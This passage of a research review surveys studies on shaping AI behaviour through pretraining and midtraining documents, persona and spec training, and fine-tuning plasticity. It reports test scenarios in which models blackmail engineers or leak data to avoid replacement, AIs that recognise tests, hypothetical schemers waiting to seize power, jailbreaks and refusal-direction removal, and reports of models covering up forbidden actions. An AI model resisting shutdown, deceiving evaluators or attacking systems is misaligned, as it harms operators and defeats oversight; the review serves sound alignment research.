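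Another possibility is that the documents help a model recognize tests. They describe thousands of contrived dilemmas in which an AI has to choose between obeying and defecting, and many alignment tests are similar. In a separate post, OpenAI notes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. If that happened here, gains should be large in artificial scenarios and small or absent in ordinary use, and the models should mention being tested more often in their written reasoning. The two chat tests with substantial gains over the version without documents were the blackmail scenario and the invented dilemmas. The test built from real conversations showed no such gain. Test awareness would produce this pattern, but so could salience, since an AI facing replacement is the kind of situation the documents describe. OpenAI did not measure test awareness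 in this experiment, though it recommends doing so.

Finally, the reversals could be chance. Each study trained one model per condition, and Tice and colleagues' error bars reflect differences between prompts, not between training runs. If the reversals are chance, repeated runs should change the models' order about half the time. Chance plausibly explains the scattered agent results, because with that many tests a few are likely to be reversed. The 13-point difference in the original study seems less likely to be chance, because it appears under all four system prompts tested and in both sets of questions. But all of those measurements come from the same two models, and the unexplained drop during midtraining suggests that one of them may be unusual.

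Salience, combined with some imitation of the AIs in the documents, fits more of these results than any other single explanation, but the evidence for it is still thin. Testing it would require repeated training runs with aligned, misaligned and undecided documents, and evaluations that a model can't easily distinguish from real use.

### When later training pulls the other way

A good default has to survive post-training data that developers don't fully control. Tice and colleagues found that their models made misaligned choices at about the same rates after further fine-tuning on harmless multiple-choice and programming data. But all four models developed emergent misalignment when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and none resisted it consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the risky financial advice, the model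 trained on documents about aligned AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

A much smaller amount of contrary fine-tuning data can undo most of the effect of midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers that follow a fair-allocation charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew cut this to 13%.

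In conversation, the model still described the charter accurately and expressed a preference for it, about as much as the model without the contrary examples did. Jose and Stastny's model similarly defended the view in its documents but still became misaligned in later training. A developer who tests a base model's good default behavior by asking about its values could therefore fail to notice that the behavior has been lost.

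RL also weakened the effect. In a smaller model fine-tuned on examples where the policies agreed, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points. When Baines and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew. They ran most conditions only once, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Still, the result suggests one reason effects might fade in a reasoning model like OpenAI's.

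### Objections to the method

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, doubted self-fulfilling misalignment before these experiments, which used the scenario as one source for their test questions. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to people who wanted it to stop publishing such scenarios. The group accepts that the effect can occur, but thinks it usually requires very prominent documents and little or no later training against it. In an experiment the group cites, a tendency to cheat fell sharply after every kind of post-training that addressed behavior, though some of it remained after training on answer format alone.

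Tice and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. Their synthetic documents were prominent, with thousands for each article question. Simple post-training removed much, but not all, of the effect of ordinary web discussion of AI. The gap between the untreated and filtered models fell from 14 points before post-training to 4 to 6 points afterwards.

Readers of an early draft raised the issue of how closely the documents resembled the test. One suggested that the benefit might come from what the documents said rather than when they appeared in training, and asked for an experiment with the same documents at the end of training. The later version of the paper includes one, and adding documents after midtraining worked about as well as adding them throughout, which supports the reader's suggestion. Similarity to the test also seems to matter. The researchers tried 881 million tokens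 of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and it worked much less well. The original documents barely changed scores on a general personality test. Their effect does extend to new dilemmas in the textbook questions, but these are still two-option dilemmas about AI safety.

Another reader worried that filtering out text about AI would leave a model without the context to judge whether an AI's action is good or bad. The model might cheat less at first but generalize worse once it did learn to cheat, because it wouldn't know which kinds of cheating people object to. The researchers replied that they don't recommend this filtering and would rather add good examples, partly because a model that knows nothing about misalignment would be of little help in research on it.

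The hardest objection concerns AIs that only pretend to be aligned. Let A be the hypothesis that an AI in the documents is sincere and S the hypothesis that it is scheming and waiting for a safe moment to act. By Bayes' rule, documents D change the odds between them as follows:

P(A|D) / P(S|D) = P(A) / P(S) × P(D|A) / P(D|S)

If a patient schemer would have done everything that the documents describe, the last factor is 1 and the documents don't change the odds of a schemer. They lower those odds only if a schemer would sometimes have acted differently. Suppose it would have acted badly in 10% of the situations described. Twenty independent documents without any bad act would then multiply the odds by 0.9²⁰, or about one eighth.

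One reader therefore proposed pretraining on documents about AIs that are used for years, get many real chances to seize power, and never take them. A critic answered that a capable scheming AI would wait for a situation that nobody can test or describe in advance, such as encountering a convincing argument against this method. The two-choice test can't rule this out, because an AI that was waiting would also choose the aligned option.

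## Teaching a character or a specification before post-training

Documents about well-behaved AIs in general don't specify which of the many characters in a model's training text represents that model. Some researchers therefore teach the base model one particular character or set of rules, and rely on post-training to attach it to the assistant. These methods have features of both aims, because they change what the base model learns but produce most of their benefit only after further training.

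### Writing a character into the pretraining text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by Julian Minder, Viktor Moskvoretskii, Raghav Singhal and colleagues, starts from the view that a base model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, and that ordinary post-training assembles an assistant from fragments of them. The researchers wanted pretraining to supply a complete character, so that post-training would only have to select it. To do this, they

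1. wrote a constitution, a set of numbered articles about how the character should think and act
2. rated 500 billion tokens of pretraining documents for harm, then chose all the harmful documents and an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of documents altogether
3. inserted a special token that marks the assistant at a random point in each chosen document, followed by a short reflection in the first person
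4. pretrained models on the documents and reflections together by next-token prediction
5. fine-tuned the models on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the same character.

Another language model wrote each reflection, given the constitution and the text that comes before the reflection in the document. After an abusive forum post, for example, the character might explain which article of the constitution the post conflicts with and why. The reflections average 53 tokens, so all 51 million added only 0.55% to the training text.

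The assistant token works somewhat like a control token. During pretraining, the character always speaks after it, and it later opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. The researchers didn't train the model to predict the token itself, so the model learned what the character says without learning to interrupt ordinary text with reflections.

### Early and late reflections

Minder and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At each size, one model had reflections throughout pretraining, one had them only in midtraining, and one had them in both. Two others had none, and one of these was also trained without the harmful documents. The midtraining-only model was trained on the same documents and reflections as the model that had reflections throughout pretraining, so comparing the two separates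 the effect of timing from the effect of amount, which Sam and colleagues' experiment on safety material could not do.

After the models went through identical post-training, the researchers tested them on questions about the constitution and on two-choice moral dilemmas that the training data did not target. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The table shows the percentage-point advantage of the model with reflections throughout.

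| Test and comparison | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Harder constitution questions, compared with midtraining only | about 7 | 14 |
| Moral dilemmas, compared with midtraining only | about 4 | 19 |
| Moral dilemmas, compared with ordinary pretraining | about 2 | 18 |

Adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve results on the dilemmas. The larger models with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice as their top values, while the others ranked learning and creativity first. But adding reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well as adding them throughout for resisting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

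In contrast, Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in training gave most of the benefit on their own dilemmas. Their documents closely resembled the test questions, while the reflections comment on ordinary web pages. Perhaps a model can learn how AIs choose in a familiar kind of dilemma late in training, but needs longer to learn general values from scattered comments.

The grammatical person of the reflections also mattered. Smaller models trained on third-person reflections or plain summaries scored close to those with ordinary pretraining on the constitution questions. This suggests that the model has to be trained on text written in the character's voice, not only on text about its values.

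These results come from small models, with one training run per condition. The researchers also scored the value tests by comparing the probabilities a model gave to each option, because models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. A preference measured this way may not predict what a model would do in a long task.

### Attaching the character to the assistant

The researchers call the last step *persona binding*. To find out what it depends on, they fine-tuned on the same user prompts with two sets of answers, one in the character's voice and one from the original datasets. The answers in the character's voice improved results on the dilemmas much more for the model with early reflections than for the ordinarily pretrained model. Using the same assistant token in both stages made little difference. Which persona the model adopts therefore seems to depend more on the character's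 style and reasoning than on the token.

Another experiment tested whether the assistant could apply parts of the constitution that appeared only in its pretraining data. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article, then gave the model prompts that called for it. Averaged over five articles, the model with early reflections cited that article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the ordinary model never cited it. Post-training on part of a character can therefore elicit some of the rest, though in this case most of the effect was lost.

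Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training controls which persona the assistant becomes but can't add values missing from pretraining. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. They used only supervised fine-tuning. They varied the share of safety examples from 0% to 60%, but those examples mostly targeted harmful requests, not the dilemmas. Different post-training data might have moved the ordinary model much further.

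### Further training and attacks

The researchers then fine-tuned the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them did worse on the value tests, but the models with early reflections still scored higher than the others. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought that rate back to about 2% and restored most of the lost performance on the value tests, regardless of the kind of pretraining.

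Values taught through documents may fade sooner. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage of such documents disappeared after training on 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction data. They conclude that developers may need to take deliberate steps to preserve it.

Minder and colleagues also subtracted the refusal direction from the models' activations. This destroyed resistance to jailbreaks in all of them, and the models with reflections lost the most. The researchers suggest that better alignment may give a model clearer internal representations of harm, which an attacker can use. The early models still led on the value tests, so this attack seems to remove a habit of refusing more easily than a character.

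### Specification documents before demonstrations

Developers often describe the behavior they want in a document called a constitution or *model spec*, then fine-tune on conversations that demonstrate that behavior. Demonstrations alone can be ambiguous because different motives may explain the same behavior. Li and colleagues therefore add a stage before fine-tuning, *model spec midtraining*, in which the base model reads synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons behind it.

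They illustrated this with demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents that explained the preferences by a different one of these values, and then fine-tuned both on the same demonstrations. The model trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions in politics. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on the documents and then the demonstrations.

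If two values predict the demonstrations equally well, then by Bayes' rule the demonstrations don't change the odds between them. The model therefore favors whichever value it inferred was more likely from the documents.

The same rule implies that the result can be fragile. If the documents make one value a million times more probable than the other, and each contrary example is twice as likely under the less probable value, twenty such examples cancel the advantage, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Real networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but Baines and colleagues saw something similar with their trading dispatchers, where a small share of contrary examples outweighed the documents. The effect also worked in the other direction. A model midtrained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% after fine-tuning with 2% contrary examples.

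### How many demonstrations a model needs

Li and colleagues also tested their method on *agentic misalignment*, a problem closer to real use. In this test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking the company's data. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence and explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning data consisted only of short conversations, without tools or a company scenario. The table shows average rates of misaligned behavior.

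| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Midtraining on 41 million tokens of spec documents improved the results at every number tested. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. In this report's terms, the documents made the base model much more steerable toward the spec.

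This is the most direct evidence that a change before post-training can reduce the amount of alignment data needed, but the reduction counts only demonstrations, not the documents. A 40-fold reduction could mean 2,000 conversations instead of 80,000. Assuming 500 tokens per conversation for illustration, that would save 39 million tokens, roughly the size of the document collection. The method may therefore save little text overall, and is most useful when good demonstrations are scarce or hard to check.

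The advantage also shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. With enough reasoned demonstrations, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment even without the documents, so the test could not measure any further benefit from them. The documents might still matter in harder situations, or they might add nothing for a company with plenty of data. The comparison across numbers of demonstrations used one training run per condition, while the rates in the table are averages over four.

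Other work attributes more of the effect to the demonstrations. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its own traits and then on conversations that displayed them. They report that the conversations were effective at making the traits carry over to new situations.

### Rules without demonstrations

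This would matter most for rules that developers can't demonstrate at all. Baines and colleagues wrote a seven-clause charter for their dispatchers and midtrained models on documents covering every clause, then fine-tuned them on examples that required only five. The models learned those five fully, with or without the documents. For the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model.

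Even this gain came partly from demonstrations, because many of the documents contained worked examples. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two clauses with general descriptions of dispatchers who follow them, the gain shrank in both models. They also invented a dialect of Python with eight new rules and demonstrated four of them. The models' use of the other four declined during fine-tuning. An attempt to reproduce Li and colleagues' results only weakly supported them.

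Differences in the kind of rule may explain part of the disagreement. The charter gives priority to crews with fewer allocations that year, then to those that have waited longest, and so on, and no step can be inferred from the others. Li and colleagues' documents explain why an agent should accept being replaced, and a model that has learned the reasons may be able to apply them to cases missing from the demonstrations.

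Li and colleagues tested whether explaining rules helps by comparing three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations, and one added detailed subrules of the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misalignment. Explanations did more to stop the models from twisting their safety rules to justify harm, which Qwen2.5 did in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

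### What carried over in Claude's training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The team suspected that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

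The team first trained the model on scenarios similar to the test, called *honeypots*, in which an AI can reach its goal by doing something unethical. They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows results for Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
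|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on honeypots improved the test scores but did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit covering many other situations. Training on advice improved both the test scores and the audit results, with about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest honeypot set. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different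 from the test.

The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote every response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without these rewrites the model misbehaved 19% of the time. These results contradict the idea that post-training can't change values much, unless Claude had already learned those values in pretraining and the advice brought them out.

The team also changed the base model's predictions by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that act admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Together with generic chat training, a large collection of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the model what the constitution contains better than chats with the same information did.

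In experiments with a smaller Claude model, versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning (RL). But the RL environments rewarded harmless behavior. When OpenAI left out safety training, the effects of its third-person documents mostly faded, and Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that did not indicate which motive was right. Perhaps the effects of such documents last when later rewards favor the same behavior.

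Binding was also incomplete. After training on the constitution, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it itself believes. The gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the models' internal workings, gave a less hopeful account of the company's progress. Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned unwanted behavior by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

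The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over from chats to a fictional company, and that other training does not carry over at all. They didn't claim to have covered every situation, and they said their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Lindsey wrote seven months later, about more capable models with more opportunities to act. Lindsey's statement gives developers choosing a method now a reason to expect gains on some unfamiliar tasks, but not to rely on them everywhere.

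### Swapping the specification

By the definitions used here, these methods mostly improve steerability. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the gain on dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations matched the character. Li and colleagues' documents also had a much larger effect when combined with demonstrations. Anthropic's documents and stories come closer to improving the default, because they reduced blackmail when followed by only generic chat training.

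But a base model that learns constitution A easily might be slow to learn constitution B. In that case, the developer has chosen a default that becomes visible later, rather than made the model steerable in general. Researchers could test this by swapping the specification after pretraining.

Researchers would need two equally capable base models, one prepared for specification A and the other for neither A nor B. They would then post-train copies of each toward A and toward B, and count the demonstrations needed to reach, say, 90% compliance in new situations. Suppose the unprepared model needs 10,000 demonstrations for either specification and the prepared one needs 500 for A. The number the prepared model needs for B would distinguish three possibilities.

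| Demonstrations of B needed by the model prepared for A | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | The preparation committed the model to A |
| 10,000 | The preparation helps with A and costs nothing elsewhere |
| 2,000 | The model has become better at learning specifications in general |

The two specifications should conflict often, and the experiment should be repeated with their order reversed, because one may be closer to what models already learn from ordinary text. Perhaps for that reason, Baines and colleagues' contrary examples weakened the charter more than they weakened profit-seeking. The final tests should also include prompts that resemble the documents about A, in case such prompts still make the model follow the old specification.

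Baines and colleagues' results suggest something like the middle row. Across three models, the mix of fine-tuning examples influenced behavior more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did. The Bayesian calculation also predicts that switching would take little evidence, since about twenty clear examples would cancel a million-to-one preference for A.

A character that a model has practiced since the start of pretraining might be harder to replace. Minder and colleagues' binding experiments don't show whether this is true, because they compared conversations in the character's voice with ordinary answers rather than with answers written to a rival constitution.

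## How readily post-training changes a base model

A developer who hasn't settled on a specification needs a base model that can learn any of several candidates. Researchers call how well a pretrained model learns new behavior or skills in fine-tuning its *plasticity*. Plasticity depends partly on choices unrelated to values, such as pretraining length and optimizer settings.

### Are a thousand examples enough?

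One early view, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which format to use with people. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this hypothesis and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

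The evidence on safety was more limited. Of the thousand training examples, 13 had responses that refused all or part of a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, so it was not dependable even though it had learned to respond like an assistant.

Later evidence has weakened the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call it "at best, an over-simplification". They found that models' reasoning improved significantly with more fine-tuning examples, and that suitable post-training helped models use knowledge that wasn't in their pretraining data.

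Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame part of the dispute on vague words such as "knowledge". They replace them with the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score δ on a task T when it can use the model's weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain training examples, weight changes or a prompt, so this measure can compare different interventions in bits. It resembles steerability as defined earlier, except that it ignores side effects. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

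Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training shortened the program by several orders of magnitude. So pretraining supplies most of the ability on these tasks, but reaching that ability can take a long program, and a developer might hope to shorten it.

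### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where more pretraining did not produce a better assistant, even if abilities come from pretraining. They named the effect *catastrophic overtraining*. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same conversations. For each checkpoint, they used the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

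The base model improved through its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, that checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It did roughly as well as a checkpoint with half its pretraining.

The researchers saw no such effect in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had read about 3,000 tokens per parameter, while the larger model had read only about 430. If the effect depends on this ratio, Reflection's Beam, at about 47, is far below the range where it appeared, but Llama 3 8B, at nearly 1,900, may be closer.

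Springer and colleagues attribute the effect to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights. They pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Early in pretraining, the models improved faster than their sensitivity grew, so their performance after the noise still improved with more training. Later, sensitivity grew faster, and performance after the noise got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower rate limited the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

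They also prove that this happens in a very simple system, a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ². But once the network has learned it, noise of variance γ² in the weights adds about 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the number of dimensions. The net change in error is

2dγ²σ − σ²

which is positive for any feature weaker than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 1, for example, a feature of strength 3 lowers the error by 6, while one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. The weak features come last, so beyond some point further pretraining does harm.

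The theory assumes that the fine-tuning task has the same features as the original task but with different strengths, and that a feature the network hasn't yet learned stays at zero during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes a strength from σ to τ, the error on the original task grows by about (τ − σ)², which outweighs the original gain of σ² when τ is more than twice σ. Overtraining is therefore inevitable only if the new task is different enough and nothing restrains the weights. A real language model meets none of these assumptions exactly, so the proof makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that overtraining must occur in large models.

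### The learning rate as an alternative explanation

Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because this improves the base model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that overtraining comes from this decay and not from the number of tokens alone. Their argument depends on *sharpness*, a measure of how steeply the loss curves upward around the model's current weights. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there, so halving η doubles that limit. A model whose learning rate has decayed can therefore end up with higher sharpness, which makes a fine-tuning step of a given size do more damage.

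Two of the models Rofin and colleagues examined, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during that time and climbed steeply once the learning rate began to decay. In SmolLM3, forgetting caused by fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of one to three billion parameters.

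The small models that Springer and colleagues trained complicate this account. All of them finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of more steps at low rates.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with one and eight billion parameters, with and without learning rate decay, and tried many fine-tuning learning rates on each. Before fine-tuning, the larger model without decay scored 0.8 points below the best model with decay. Afterwards it scored 1.1 points above. The smaller model without decay went from 1.7 points below to 0.3 above. When the researchers added midtraining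 and kept the learning rate constant through that stage too, the models without decay led after fine-tuning by 0.8 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger.

Here too, the choice is between a better default and a better response to intervention, but it concerns skills rather than harm. The tests before and after fine-tuning differed, so the results don't give a break-even point. Still, a developer who publishes a base model mainly for others to fine-tune has some reason to skip the decay or to publish a checkpoint from before it.

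Rofin and colleagues call sharp models more plastic because they learn and forget more with each step, while Yano and colleagues call flat models more adaptable because they end up better. Both descriptions fit a sharp model that changes easily but with more side effects. Because steerability depends partly on side effects, the flat model is more steerable.

Fine-tuners can also reduce the damage themselves by using a lower learning rate. In four one-billion-parameter models, Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates preserved more general ability at the same training loss. Higher rates changed the models' internal representations more for the same progress on the new data.

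### Weight decay

Another optimizer setting has a similar effect. After each ordinary update, *weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly toward zero:

θₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − ηλθₜ

Here θₜ is the weights before the update, θ′ₜ is the weights after it, and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.0004 and λ at its usual value of 0.1, the decay removes 0.004% of a weight at each step. This adds up over many thousands of steps, so a weight stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it.

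In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models that differed only in weight decay (λ), then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Six required written reasoning, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one was safety training. The table shows which λ gave the lowest loss after pretraining and which gave the best average result on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

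| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The standards agree only for the largest model, on which the researchers tried just three values of λ. In the last row, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and lowered average accuracy on five standard tests from 61% to 60%, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning. At a λ of 1.0, it still did better after fine-tuning than at 0.1, but its accuracy before fine-tuning was only 56%.

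Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the final result, which also depends on where a model starts. The starting point can't explain the last row, where the model that started worse finished ahead. In the other rows, a larger λ sometimes improved the base model too, so a better final result there is weaker evidence of plasticity.

The reason weight decay helps is less certain. Linear probes for sentiment and topic were more accurate in models trained with more weight decay, which recalls the Harvard team's argument that a clearly represented concept is easier to steer. Stronger decay also simplified some of the attention matrices and reduced overfitting to the pretraining text. Any of these effects could explain the benefit or be a by-product. More plastic models sometimes lost more of their earlier ability in fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also warn that a lower pretraining loss may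 be worth more than plasticity for very large or heavily trained models.

### Putting the fine-tuning data into pretraining

A developer can choose optimizer settings without knowing the later task. If the task is known, its data can be included in pretraining from the start, as Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) recommend in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. For each of three specialist collections of about 300 million tokens, they pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% from that collection, and then fine-tuned on the collection until the loss on unseen text stopped falling. The table compares these models with ones that were trained on the collection only in fine-tuning.

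| Collection | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal results | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75-fold | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56-fold | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40-fold | 23% |

On proofs, the small model with early exposure beat a model three times its size that had none. Early exposure also reduced forgetting. The model started fine-tuning closer to its target and needed less change, as expected from the earlier KL divergence calculation.

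Repeating the music collection in pretraining did surprisingly little harm when it was spread thinly through other text. A model that had already trained on the collection 33 times overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model training on it for the first time. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, a common precaution, helped the second model but didn't eliminate the difference.

With only 3 or 30 million tokens of music, the method's gains shrank as pretraining lengthened and could turn into losses. For the 30-million-token set, adding the data only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better. This matters for alignment because good demonstrations are scarce. *LIMA*'s training set was under a million tokens, and repeating something that small throughout pretraining would probably teach the model to recite it. Developers who generate millions of varied documents about a character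 or specification avoid that problem.

Early exposure to a domain makes that domain easier to learn later, but that isn't the same as making the model more plastic in general. Baek and colleagues didn't test whether a model prepared for chemistry became slower to learn music.

### The pull of the pretrained distribution

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) proposes that language models are *elastic*, meaning that they resist leaving their pretrained behavior and return to it quickly when further fine-tuning disturbs them.

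Their theory starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict a collection is learning to compress it. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. Suppose that it has compressed a large pretraining collection D₁ and a small alignment collection D₂, and somebody adds a little of some third collection. Compression of both gets worse, but it worsens faster for D₂, by a factor on the order of

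|D₁| / |D₂|

If a hypothetical model had 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion tokens of alignment data, the pretraining data would be 10,000 times larger. Ji and colleagues compare this imbalance to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more.

The calculation treats the model as if it compressed all the collections at once, but alignment comes after pretraining, and recent training has more influence than its size would suggest. If only size mattered, *LIMA*'s 750,000 tokens could hardly have changed how a model responds. The theory also assumes a particular statistical distribution of responses, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption its main weakness.

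To test resistance, the researchers saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions use different text, so the loss may have been lower only because the earlier checkpoints' responses were easier to predict.

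To test whether models return to their pretrained behavior, two models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The test was repeated with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining. But training on unsafe answers itself teaches a model to give them, so a falling score doesn't prove that the model is returning to its pretrained behavior.

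Harmless data provides a cleaner test of elasticity. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on chemistry data that contained nothing unsafe, and the assistants became much easier to jailbreak, as elasticity would predict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples and attributes most of the return toward the base model's behavior to the examples that differ most from what the aligned model would have written.

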